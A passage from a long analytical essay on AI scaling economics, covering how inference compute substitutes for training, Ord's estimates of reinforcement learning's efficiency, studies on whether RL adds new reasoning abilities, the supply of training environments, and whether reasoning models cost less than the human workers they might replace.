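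On GPQA Diamond, the gain from GPT-4o to o1 was about ninefold. Across three science and mathematics tests and several pairs of models, estimates of the gain ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10. The reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than their counterparts. About 10% of a wider set of benchmarks showed essentially no gain from reasoning.

Epoch AI compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on and off to separate the effect of training from that of longer thinking. With extended thinking off, the model achieved about half of the total gain over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, measured in multiples of compute. If the total gain were tenfold, for example, training would account for a factor of about 3.2 and longer thinking for another 3.2.

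The two results differ partly because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, even with extended thinking switched off, wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by Epoch AI's count. Epoch AI counts the benefit of those extra tokens as a gain from training, while Ord counts it as a gain from longer answers. On MATH, Ord's line rises 28 points over a thirtyfold increase in tokens, or about 5.7 points per doubling. Doubling the length of the answers would therefore add almost as much as the 6 points he attributes to RL. Counting those 5.7 points as a gain from training would raise training's share of the improvement on that test from 18% to about 34%.

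The rest of the difference probably comes from the units. Ord uses percentage points and Epoch AI uses multiples of compute, and on an S-shaped curve the same multiple adds many points in the middle but few near the ends. Ord's method is better for the narrow question of what each use costs, because it compares answers of equal length, while Epoch AI's is better for judging how much pretraining the new method replaced.

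Both estimates rely on little data. Anthropic has not confirmed how it made Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and any other improvement between the two versions would count as a gain from RL. Epoch AI also warns that its curve leaves out other advances in training methods, which could make its estimate of the total gain too low. Both estimates of the split between RL and longer answers also depend on how long the researchers let the model think, since more thinking increases the share that comes from longer answers.

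### How much inference replaces how much training?

Ord estimated that if pretraining stalls, making up for one missing GPT generation would take roughly 1,000 times as much inference compute. Each full step between generations has the effect of about 100 times as much training compute.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 small neural networks to play Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. A network could look further ahead by searching more positions before each move, which takes more inference compute. For each tenfold increase in training compute, a network needed about 15 times less search to play equally well. A hundredfold increase in training compute would therefore replace about 225 times as much inference compute.

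The second source, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, compared five techniques and found that the rate depended on the task:

- For most language tasks, 10 to 100 times the inference could replace about 10 times the training.
- Where a task involves sequential reasoning or splits into easier parts, 100 to 1,000 times the inference could replace about 100 times the training.
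- Where a program can check answers cheaply and failed attempts cost little, 100,000 to 1,000,000 times the inference could replace 1,000 to 10,000 times the training. They had seen this only in programming and formal mathematics.

Ord's figure is thus at the high-compute end of their range for reasoning tasks. The two sources are not fully independent, because Villalobos and Atkinson reused and extended Jones's Hex experiments. Their report came out more than a year before o1. They included chain of thought among their techniques but had no estimate of how far it could replace training.

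This trade-off also holds only over a limited range. In Hex, it disappeared as the networks approached perfect play. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* puts the range at "often a few orders of magnitude" (factors of ten), with diminishing returns beyond it. Longer thinking therefore can't keep replacing successive generations of larger base models at a rate of 1,000 to 100.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) provides a newer estimate, based on reasoning models trained with about 10^24 and 10^25 operations. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, the models with less training compute needed 1.6 million tokens and those with more needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but the token counts differ by a factor of only about 14. If that factor held for a second tenfold increase in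 training compute, 100 times the training would substitute for about 200 times the inference, close to the result from Hex. However, the comparison is between different models, and the ones with more training compute may also have had better training methods.

On reasoning tasks, making up for one missing generation of pretraining seems to take roughly 200 to 1,000 times as much inference compute. Even a 200-fold increase would raise the cost of each answer so much that price, discussed later, would decide whether automation is practical.

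### Thinking for longer than in training

All these estimates assume that a model can use the extra compute. Tillman, writing for Forethought in November 2026, argues that companies have recently learned to make models benefit from more of it. Suppose a model's chains of thought never exceeded 100,000 tokens during RL. With the earlier kind of inference scaling, performance at test time improves up to about 100,000 tokens and then stops improving. Tillman thinks there is good evidence that o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were limited in this way. With the newer kind, which he calls compute extrapolation, performance keeps improving at a million tokens or more, even though the model never used that many in training.

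One unusually long task in training shouldn't change the verdict, since a model learns little from a single task. Tillman therefore measures from a threshold, N, chosen so that 99% of training compute goes to tasks that each use no more than N. He describes extrapolation beyond that point with two numbers. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops improving. The slope, p, compares the actual improvement with the earlier trend, f:

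performance at C = f(N) + p × [f(C) − f(N)]

If a model gained 5 points from each doubling of compute up to N, that trend would predict another 10 points at four times N. If the model gained only 5, its slope would be 0.5. A slope of zero would mean the extra compute didn't improve the score.

The difference is large for a developer whose base model no longer improves. Under the earlier kind of scaling, the developer would have to run RL on week-long tasks before customers could benefit from a week of thinking. With compute extrapolation, the developer could train on shorter tasks, and customers could buy longer thinking when they need it.

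Tillman believes companies began to master this only within the past year, and perhaps only in some fields. He expects it to work best in areas such as mathematics and cybersecurity, where a model can recognise small steps forward. He thinks the ceiling in many cases may be a thousand or even a million times N, or there may be none. Outsiders can't easily check this judgement because companies don't publish how much compute they use per task in training. AISI mentions a test in which a recent model used up to a billion tokens to rebuild an existing program, and made progress that earlier models could not. This result fits Tillman's account, but it could also be explained by the company simply having trained the model on much longer tasks.

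Ruiloba Portilla's data from August 2026 support a more cautious view, because scores levelled off or fell beyond some number of tokens in every half-year of releases he examined. That number generally grew over time on most of his benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks consist of questions with short answers, however, so they might not reveal gains on very long projects.

### Larger problems and larger models

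In a September 2026 experiment, Laber and colleagues measured how success changes when a problem gets longer but no harder in kind. They tested five distilled models, which DeepSeek had made by training smaller models to imitate R1's outputs. The models had 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights and no tools. One task was to add up lists of 2 to 500 whole numbers between 0 and 100, with 100 different lists at each length. The models could write up to 75,000 tokens per answer.

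The chance of a correct answer fell roughly exponentially with the number of items. Leaving out the floor that the researchers allow for, and assuming that the shortest problems are always solved, their formula becomes

p(n) = e^(−n/ν)

where n is the number of items and ν is a measure of the model's reach. On addition, ν was about 26 for the smallest model and 364 for the largest. By this simplified formula, the largest model would add 100 numbers correctly 76% of the time and 500 numbers 25% of the time. The smallest would manage 100 numbers only about 2% of the time.

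We would expect exponential decay if a model had a small, constant chance of an error at each step, as in the earlier example of a ten-step project. For the largest model, that chance would be about 0.3% per number. To handle lists twice as long with the same success rate, it would have to make half as many errors per number. Extra tokens lower the error rate only if the model uses them to find and correct its mistakes.

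Reach grew more slowly than model size, with each doubling of the number of weights multiplying ν by about 1.6. The larger models solved longer problems but did not use clearly fewer tokens for their correct answers. Since all five models had learned to reason from the same teacher, the results suggest that the underlying model still limits what a long chain of thought can achieve. However, the base models came from two different families, so size was not the only thing that varied.

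These models were also old and small by late-2026 standards, and had learned by imitation instead of going through RL themselves. An agent with tools would add 500 numbers without error by writing a line of code, so the experiment is more relevant to long work that no tool can do or check, such as reading 500 contract clauses and judging whether any conflict.

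## How far can reinforcement learning take a base model that has stopped improving?

If a base model has stopped improving, its developer can still train it further with reinforcement learning (RL). Compute may limit how far this goes, because RL needs much more of it than pretraining does for each thing the model learns. The base model may also limit the gains, if RL can only strengthen abilities that pretraining produced.

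### How RL on verifiable tasks works

Researchers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. In a widely used version called GRPO, each round of training has five steps:

1. The developer's software selects a batch of tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers.
2. The current model attempts each task several times, often 8 or 16, and writes a new chain of thought each time.
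3. The checking program gives an attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
4. The software compares each reward with the average for that task. The result is the attempt's advantage.
5. The software adjusts the weights to make the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more likely, and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

The advantage is

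advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose the model solves a problem in two of eight attempts. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update pushes the model strongly towards each success and weakly away from each failure. Every token in a correct attempt gets the same advantage, even if it belongs to a pointless detour, because the reward depends only on the final answer.

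If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model then learns nothing from the problems just beyond its reach, which are the ones it most needs to learn from. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem will fail all eight attempts 92% of the time. The model also learns nothing from problems it always solves, so this kind of RL depends on a supply of tasks it solves some of the time.

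### Why RL learns less from the same compute

During pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Ord measures this feedback in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Learning which of about 100,000 possible tokens comes next provides at most about 16 bits. A model that already knows a lot about language can predict much of that, and Ord estimates that about 3 bits per token remain for most of pretraining.

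In RL on tasks that are graded only as pass or fail, a model gets at most one bit of information from each attempt. If an attempt takes 10,000 tokens, which Ord considers reasonable for models of o1's generation, that is at most 0.0001 bits per token, or 30,000 times less than in pretraining. He guesses that an attempt takes about a million tokens for software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, which widens the gap to a factor of 3 million. The model gets a full bit only when its success rate is 50%. At 99%, an attempt provides only about 0.08 bits on average, so training a model from fairly reliable to very reliable takes a lot of compute.

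These ratios are upper limits, not direct measures of how much a model learns, and Ord warns that his argument may be much weaker than it first seems. A developer can give partial credit, which provides more than one bit. The bits also differ in value, since whether an attempt succeeded always matters to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty website comment matters very little. RL's success with so little information suggests that this difference is large.

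### Ord's exchange rates

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates what RL achieves in practice from training curves that OpenAI published. In the o1 chart described earlier, accuracy on the AIME rose from about 20% to 80%, or 30 percentage points per tenfold increase in inference compute. In the chart beside it, a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised accuracy only from about 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points per tenfold increase.

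As the RL line is about half as steep, RL needs roughly twice as many tenfold increases to produce the same gain. As a formula,

equivalent increase in inference ≈ √(increase in RL)

Ten times as much RL is therefore worth about three times as much inference, and 10,000 times as much RL is worth about 100 times as much. The 10,000 is rounded up, since at exactly 16.5 points per tenfold increase, going from 20% to 80% would take about 4,300 times as much RL. A later OpenAI chart shows almost the same slope over a wider range, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% as RL compute increased 10,000-fold between the earliest version of o1 and the final version of o3.

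The exchange rate also fits a comparison between finished models. OpenAI used about ten times as much RL for o3 as for o1, and o3 needed about a third as many tokens to reach the same score. GPT-5 needed about a third as many as o3, which Ord considers consistent with another tenfold increase in RL. But he infers that increase from the expected pattern, so the GPT-5 result can't confirm the exchange rate.

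By the earlier estimates, replacing one GPT generation of pretraining takes 200 to 1,000 times as much inference. Under Ord's rule, achieving the same gain through RL takes 40,000 to 1,000,000 times as much RL.

### Why the first gains were nearly free

This inefficiency did not matter much at first, because companies were spending so little on RL. The table sets pretraining compute at 1 and shows the effect of repeated tenfold increases in RL compute.

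| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

By Ord's rule, each row's tenfold increase in RL compute improves the model as much as tripling the number of tokens it uses to answer. Going from 0.01 to 0.1 times the pretraining compute added only 9% to the cost of training, while getting the same gain from inference would have tripled the cost of every answer. Once RL and pretraining use equal amounts of compute, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total cost of training by 5.5.

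In November 2025, Ord estimated that RL compute had already grown about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. A second millionfold increase would multiply the total by almost a million. For xAI, which trained Grok 4 on 200,000 chips, he calculated that this would mean replacing every chip with five data centres of 200,000 chips each and using five years' worth of the world's electricity. He thought companies could still afford 10 or 100 times as much RL as GPT-5 used, but that further gains would then stop being cheap.

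Josh You had described a similar ceiling earlier in 2025, in Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*. OpenAI released o3 only four months after o1, and he noted that RL compute could not keep growing tenfold every few months. He expected it to catch up with the compute used in the largest training runs, perhaps within a year, and then to grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year.

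A pretraining plateau would change this calculation a little, because a developer with a finished base model could spend its whole training budget on RL. If it had been splitting the budget equally, RL compute would double once, which by Ord's rule is equivalent to about 1.4 times as much inference. After that, RL would keep improving the frozen base model, but at fourfold growth a year, the tenfold increase in RL compute needed for each gain equivalent to tripling the thinking time would take about 20 months, about five times as long as the step from o1 to o3.

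### How much RL companies were using by 2026

The ceiling matters only if companies are near it, and few of them publish how much compute they use for RL. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) puts the RL for DeepSeek's R1-Zero at 100,000 chip-hours, or 3.75% of pretraining compute. For R1, which DeepSeek developed after R1-Zero, Epoch AI estimated about 20%, at a cost of roughly $1 million. Some good reasoning models needed much less, such as Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, which used under 0.01%. But that model had first learned from chains of thought written by an OpenAI model, so its own RL was only part of what made it good at reasoning.

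The share then rose quickly, at least at some companies. A chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company had used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, disclosed that it had used more compute to post-train its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pretraining the base model. Cursor had increased RL twentyfold on the same base model. The article treats this as evidence that the leading laboratories were also using more compute for post-training than for pretraining, but one company with a specialised product isn't enough to establish that. The ratio also depends on the size of the base model, since a small one takes less compute to pretrain.

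*Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports that more than half of Scale AI's training work involved RL by February 2026, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. Scale AI supplies training data to companies such as Google DeepMind and Meta, so the figure reflects what its customers were ordering and doesn't show how they divided their compute.

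OpenAI may have been applying more and more RL to a single base model while its perplexity graph was nearly flat. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o as their base, and that for 18 months OpenAI's models improved only through RL and other post-training. If the outside analysts are right, RL can improve a single base model a great deal. But OpenAI was scaling up RL from almost nothing during those 18 months, which a developer can do only once.

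### Is the exchange rate right?

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of Ord's account, including that more inference often seems to be the more efficient choice for a task the model can already solve, and that RL helps largely by making longer outputs useful. But it warns against relying on the figure of 10,000. The slopes come from a few points on charts without numbers on their horizontal axes, and scaling trends often depend on details that outsiders can't see.

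Ord's November 2025 paper had already answered part of this. It reproduces a version of the o1 charts in which OpenAI labelled the relative amounts of compute, and the labels confirm that both charts cover a hundredfold range. The small number of data points is still a problem, as is the reliance on one company and one kind of mathematics test.

A stronger objection is that the slope can change. Epoch AI points to experiments by Khatri and colleagues in which an improved RL method gained more than twice as much from each increase in compute as the standard GRPO method. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of its costs, and companies have since developed better and more varied training tasks. If OpenAI doubled the slope on the o1 chart, a tenfold increase in RL compute would add about 33 points, slightly more than a tenfold increase in inference compute,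 and Ord's gap would disappear. We don't know whether OpenAI has doubled the slope, because the experiments used far less compute than o1 or o3.

The same experiments led to the first large study of scaling laws for RL. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 chip-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion weights, and found that performance followed an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

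R is the share of attempts that succeed, R₀ is its starting value, A is its ceiling and C is RL compute. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply R rises with compute. Suppose a model starts at 30% with a ceiling of 60%, B is 1 and M is 10,000 chip-hours. It reaches 45% after 10,000 chip-hours, 57% after 100,000 and just under 60% after a million, so the last tenfold increase in compute adds less than 3 points.

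When the researchers fitted the curve to the first half of a run of 100,000 chip-hours, it closely predicted the second half. But the ceiling depended on more than the base model. It rose from 52% to 61% when they computed the model's final layer at higher numerical precision, and it also changed with the training objective. Other adjustments mostly affected how quickly the model approached its ceiling. The formula also assumes fixed training data, and in these experiments more compute meant more passes over the same 50,000 or so mathematics problems. Some of the flattening may therefore have come from running out of fresh problems.

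The base model still mattered a great deal. According to the summary of this work in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), scaling a larger model was the most effective way to raise performance. The larger model matched and then surpassed the 8-billion-weight model with one-sixth of the RL compute. Developers would lose this advantage if pretraining stopped improving.

It is hard to tell from a short training run whether performance is near a ceiling. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve and a straight line on a logarithmic scale to two training runs, and the two fitted almost equally well. When they extended both runs to nearly twice the compute, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one also trained on programming levelled off. Predictions were reliable for mathematics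 but much less reliable for programming and planning, so a relationship between compute and performance measured on the AIME may not hold for office work.

### Does RL add abilities or make existing ones more reliable?

Compute matters less if the base model limits what RL can achieve. To test whether it does, researchers compare the model's pass@k before and after RL. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@256 shows what share of problems the model can solve at all.

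Suppose a base model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts, and RL raises this to 60%. Pass@1 increases thirtyfold, but pass@256 hardly changes, because the base model already had a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. As the number of attempts grows, the base model should catch up if RL only makes existing abilities more reliable, but the trained model should stay ahead if RL adds new ones.

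Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that base models caught up with the trained ones and then overtook them. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, during RL on 2,000 competition mathematics problems, with another 821 kept for testing.

| RL steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
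|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Reinforcement learning more than quadrupled the model's ordinary accuracy on the training problems but slightly reduced the number it could solve at least once. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. The same pattern appeared with several other models, in programming and in problems with images. Six RL algorithms gave similar results.

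One objection is that a model with hundreds of attempts may guess the right numerical answer. To check this, Yue and colleagues read the chains of thought behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems. On one set, the base model had solved 25 such problems, and at least one chain of thought was sound for 24 of them. Guessing also almost never works in programming, where a solution has to pass a series of tests.

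By contrast, a model distilled from R1's chains of thought solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts, so the small model could learn new ways of reasoning from a stronger one. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to the RL methods of the time. They suggest that larger training runs, better exploration or many turns of interaction with an environment might produce new abilities.

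### The studies that dispute this

Several later studies accept that pass@256 often falls but question the reason. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) attribute the fall to training too long on problems the model can already solve. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts is already close to 100%. More training on that problem can barely raise pass@256, but it makes the model concentrate on fewer approaches, so it can lose rare solutions to other problems.

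In their experiment, 15 further passes through the training problems raised average pass@1 on two difficult tests from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Similarly, in Yue and colleagues' table, most of the gain on test problems came in the first 150 steps and most of the loss came later. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. A model trained with GRPO would learn nothing from such problems, but their basic method gives a wrong answer a reward of −1, which presumably makes the model less likely to repeat approaches that fail.

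They also found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during ordinary RL. This is weaker evidence of new abilities than it sounds, because a model with a 0.3% chance of solving a problem will fail 256 times in a row 46% of the time. Some of these problems were probably just very hard for the base model. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also reports that the losses occur among problems the base model rarely solves. RL can make the model settle on a wrong approach before the correct one appears in any of its attempts.

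The direction of the change also depends on the task. Cheng and colleagues confirmed the fall for most mathematics tests, this time with up to 1,024 attempts. But on BoxNet, a task that their base model rarely solved, RL on mathematics raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. The trained model used fewer strategies per question than the base model, 2.66 on average instead of 3.24, but 12.7% of its answers followed a strategy absent from the base model's 16 attempts at the same question.

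Sixteen attempts are too few to show that the base model could never have used those strategies. Cheng and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model, RL can widen the range of solved problems just by making rare strategies more common. A strategy that the base model uses once in 10,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of appearing in 1,024 attempts. If RL makes it a hundred times more common, the problem seems newly solvable even though the base model could already use the strategy.

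The largest improvement comes from Cai and colleagues, who tested five models on three sets of mathematics problems. Ordinary RL lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points compared with the base models, while their method raised it by 9.8 points. In each of three rounds, they found the problems at the edge of a model's ability, showed it worked solutions to only 20 of them, and then continued with RL. However, the solutions came from a teacher, so the gain is partly due to distillation. A company with the best base model would have no stronger model to learn from, and would need human experts or extensive search to produce the examples.

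*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation that makes the two sides seem closer. Errors multiply over a long problem, as in the earlier ten-step example. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes a 50-step problem about once in 70,000 attempts. If RL raises its accuracy to 95% per step, it succeeds about 8% of the time. RL can therefore make a practically impossible task possible just by improving skills the model already had.

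Evidence from models' internal representations still favours the view that RL mainly redirects abilities the base model already has. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that, in arithmetic, RL changes which outputs a model tends to produce but leaves its internal representations of reasoning errors largely unchanged.

### What each answer means for a frozen base model

If RL only makes existing abilities more reliable, the base model limits how much RL can achieve, but current models may be well below that limit. Yue and colleagues' trained model solved 28.3% of the test problems on a single attempt, while its base model could solve 69.1% within 256 attempts. Perfect RL would close that gap of about 41 points without adding any new abilities. This would be particularly useful in office work, because RL needs a checker only during training, so customers could use the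 model without one. But no amount of spending on RL would enable the model to complete a project that needs something the base model never produces.

If RL can add abilities, a frozen base model has no such ceiling, and progress depends on compute and the supply of suitable tasks. At Ord's exchange rate, that progress would still take a lot of compute.

The studies so far fit a middle view, in which RL cannot easily find an approach that the base model almost never tries, but can combine and strengthen ordinary skills until the model succeeds at much longer tasks. Epoch AI likewise believes that RL has let models do tasks they could not do before with any amount of inference, including many of the tasks METR uses to measure time horizons. That is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of Yue and colleagues' result, though nobody can run a base model enough times on an hour-long task to be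 sure. Most of the controlled studies used models with 7 to 32 billion weights, short problems and modest amounts of RL, so they provide little evidence about how far RL could take a leading company's base model.

### Where the training tasks come from

RL gets less out of a set of problems as the model learns to solve them. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, problems that the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts grew from 16% to 64% of the training signal. After the fifth pass through the problems, success on them kept rising from about 69% to 77%, but accuracy on new problems stayed at around 72%. More compute no longer improved the model's general performance, and the developer would have needed harder or more varied problems to improve it further.

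Epoch AI's Josh You wrote in 2025 that the finite supply of difficult problems with checkable answers could limit reinforcement learning. Developers may struggle to find, write or generate enough different ones. They may also have to run many experiments to learn which problems help, which could make developing a reasoning model far more expensive than its final training run.

Training a model for office work often requires an environment rather than just questions and answers. An environment is a simulated workplace where the model can act and a program can check the result. Kantrowitz reports that to teach a model to use banking websites, trainers have to build almost every step a user might take. Scale AI's head of product for agents and RL environments told him that skills learned this way carry over to new situations to some extent, but with "fundamental limitations". Scale AI supplies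 such environments, so it has a reason to stress the need for more of them.

Ord expects RL to produce narrower gains than pretraining did. A larger pretraining run improved a model on thousands of subjects that nobody had chosen, whereas RL improves it mainly on the tasks the developer selects. For example, an RL system that played Go better than any human could not play tic-tac-toe. That example exaggerates the problem, because today's models start from a much broader base. Still, Cheng and colleagues found that RL on mathematics raised scores in some other fields and lowered them in others. If the base model stops improving, developers might therefore have to build environments for one kind of work after another, probably starting with work that is valuable and easy to check.

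## Does a reasoning model cost less than the person it would replace?

When a reasoning model can complete a task, it usually costs much less than a person would charge. On software tasks near the limit of a model's ability, the model seems to have cost around 3% as much as a person. But customers also pay for failed attempts and for someone to check the results, and these costs can easily exceed the price of the tokens. If base models stopped improving, customers would depend more on long, expensive reasoning, and prices would probably fall more slowly.

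### What an hour of AI work cost in 2025

In December 2025, Ord asked in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* whether METR's time horizons were growing only because more money was being spent on running the models. Over about seven years, models had grown 4,000-fold in size, and the number of tokens they generated per task had grown about 100,000-fold.

Ord calculates a model's hourly cost by dividing what it costs to run on a task at its 50% time horizon by the hours that task takes a person. A model with a two-hour horizon that costs $20 to run on a two-hour task has an hourly cost of $10, however quickly it finishes.

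He took his figures from a METR chart that plots each model's time horizon against the amount it may spend on a task. If h(x) is the horizon at a spending limit of x dollars, then

hourly cost = x / h(x)

At low spending limits, doubling the money more than doubles the horizon, so the hourly cost falls. The hourly cost is lowest at what Ord calls the model's sweet spot, where 1% more money lengthens the horizon by exactly 1%. Beyond it, the horizon grows more slowly than spending. At what he calls the saturation point, 10% more money lengthens the horizon by only 1%. He admits that this definition is somewhat arbitrary, but it roughly matches where each curve visibly levels off.

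| | Lower hourly cost | Higher hourly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Human software engineer | $120 | $120 |
| Grok 4 | $0.40, at its sweet spot | $13, where its curve levels off |
| GPT-5 | $13, on 45-minute tasks | $120, on 2-hour tasks |
| o3 | $40, at its sweet spot | $350, at its full horizon of 1.5 hours |

On these figures, GPT-5 cost about $240 on a two-hour task, as much as an engineer, and failed half the time. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and at the saturation point. Ord saw this as moderate evidence that unsustainable growth in inference compute was driving part of METR's trend. He expected practical uses of AI agents to fall further and further behind that trend.

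The figures describe models from 2025 and earlier, and Ord doubted some of the figures. He was puzzled that OpenAI's reasoning models cost so much more than those of Anthropic and xAI. METR seemed to have estimated the OpenAI models' prices from o1's, so the true costs could have been several times lower. The gap between OpenAI's models and the rest was smaller on a similar METR chart that counted tokens instead of dollars. Ord therefore warned against relying heavily on the finding that some models cost as much as people.

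### Is the cost ratio rising?

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, drew the earlier distinction between taking on larger tasks and spending more on the same task. By that distinction, higher spending is a warning only if the cost also rises relative to the human price. If a new model completes longer tasks at the same 3% of the human price, its successor can do the same. But if the improvement comes from spending 60% instead of 3%, the next model can spend little more before a person becomes cheaper.

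Greenblatt uses graphs of invented data to show what the difference would look like, so they are not evidence of what happened. He suspects most of the progress in 2025 came without a higher cost ratio. He allows for exceptions, such as the AI systems that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably depended on much more compute relative to the human cost.

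Ord's hourly cost already adjusts for task length, and he agrees that there is no problem if costs and horizons grow at the same rate. The two therefore disagree more about what the measurements show than about what to measure.

A later analysis of METR's public data supports Greenblatt. It covered tasks that each model had completed and that were about as long as the model's time horizon. The leading models typically cost about 3% as much as a human on these tasks, and that percentage had not risen as horizons grew from minutes to hours. GPT-5 completed tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29.

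This is far below Ord's figure mainly because his chart shows the spending limit for a single task, and most tasks cost much less. If a model completes nine tasks for $1 each and a tenth, much longer one for $20, it needs a limit of $20 to complete them all, but its average cost is $2.90 per task. Ord divides the limit by the time horizon, which overstates typical hourly costs by an estimated factor of 9 to 64, according to the later analysis.

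The 3% figure covers only successful attempts, and models may succeed mostly on tasks that happen to be cheap. Including failures raised the ratio noticeably for o1 and o3, whose failed attempts were also expensive, but changed it little for most other models. The analysis also estimated prices from total token counts, assuming equal numbers of input and output tokens. The true ratio could plausibly be a few times higher than 3%, but these errors would have to be enormous for it to be near 100%.

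A stricter test in the same analysis counted a task only if the model completed it for less than 1/32 of the human cost. The time horizon still doubled about every three months, almost exactly as fast as with no cost limit. On METR's tasks, at least, progress did not depend on the model's cost rising relative to the human's.

### When using the model saves money

A low cost ratio doesn't guarantee a saving, because somebody has to find the failures and do that work again. Consider a company that gives every task to a model, has an employee check the result and pays a person to redo whatever failed. Let c be the cost of one attempt by the model, v the cost of checking it, H the cost of having a person do the task, and s the model's success rate. The average cost per task is

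c + v + (1 − s)H

Without the model, the company would pay H, so the model saves money only if

c + v < sH

If a person charges $120, the model succeeds half the time, and checking costs $30, then the right-hand side is $60, so the model must cost less than $30 per attempt. The table keeps the same prices for the person and the checking but varies the success rate. In the last column, the model costs $4, or about 3% of the person's price.

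| Success rate | Break-even cost of an attempt | Average cost per task with a $4 model |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $0 | $124 |
| 50% | $30 | $94 |
| 80% | $66 | $58 |
| 95% | $84 | $40 |

With a 50% success rate, a model that costs 3% as much as a person reduces the company's costs by only about 22%. Making the model free would save another $4 per task, but raising its success rate to 80% would save $36. At these prices, a developer can save customers more by making a model more reliable than by making it cheaper. Longer reasoning can therefore be worth its price. If a company had to spend $20 instead of $4 on each attempt to raise the success rate from 50% to 80%, it would still save $20 per task.

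The cost of checking a model's work varies even more than model prices. When a program can do the checking, it costs almost nothing, so a model that succeeds only 5% of the time would save money on a $120 task if each attempt cost less than $6. Checking a legal memo for missing cases may take nearly as long as writing it. If each check on a $120 task costs $60, a model that succeeds half the time can't save money even if it is free, because each success requires two checks on average.

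The answer also depends on how much the person is paid. Ord's $120 an hour is the cost of a software engineer, but the median project in the Remote Labor Index cost $200 and took 11.5 hours. At the 2.5% automation rate of October 2025, a company would have had to spend less than $5 on the model and checking combined to save money on such a project.

The company could also let the model try again before calling in a person. METR (2026) describes cost-of-pass, which is the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success. A $4 attempt that works half the time has a cost-of-pass of $8. If the company also pays $30 to check every attempt, it pays an average of $68 for each success, well below the $94 in the table. This assumes that each new attempt has the same chance of success as the first. If the model can do half of the tasks every time and the other half never, retrying adds cost without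 producing more successes. Most real work probably lies between these extremes.

The break-even formula also assumes that the checker catches every failure. If a mistake that costs $1,000 to fix gets through in one task out of 50, the average cost per task rises by $20, which uses up most of the $26 the company was saving. People also make expensive mistakes, so a fair comparison would count only the model's additional ones. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of research on AI systems for professional work, cites evidence that agents with similar accuracy can need different amounts of human assessment to reach the same reliability. One reason could be that some agents' errors are harder to spot because they look like good work.

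### What completed tasks cost in 2026

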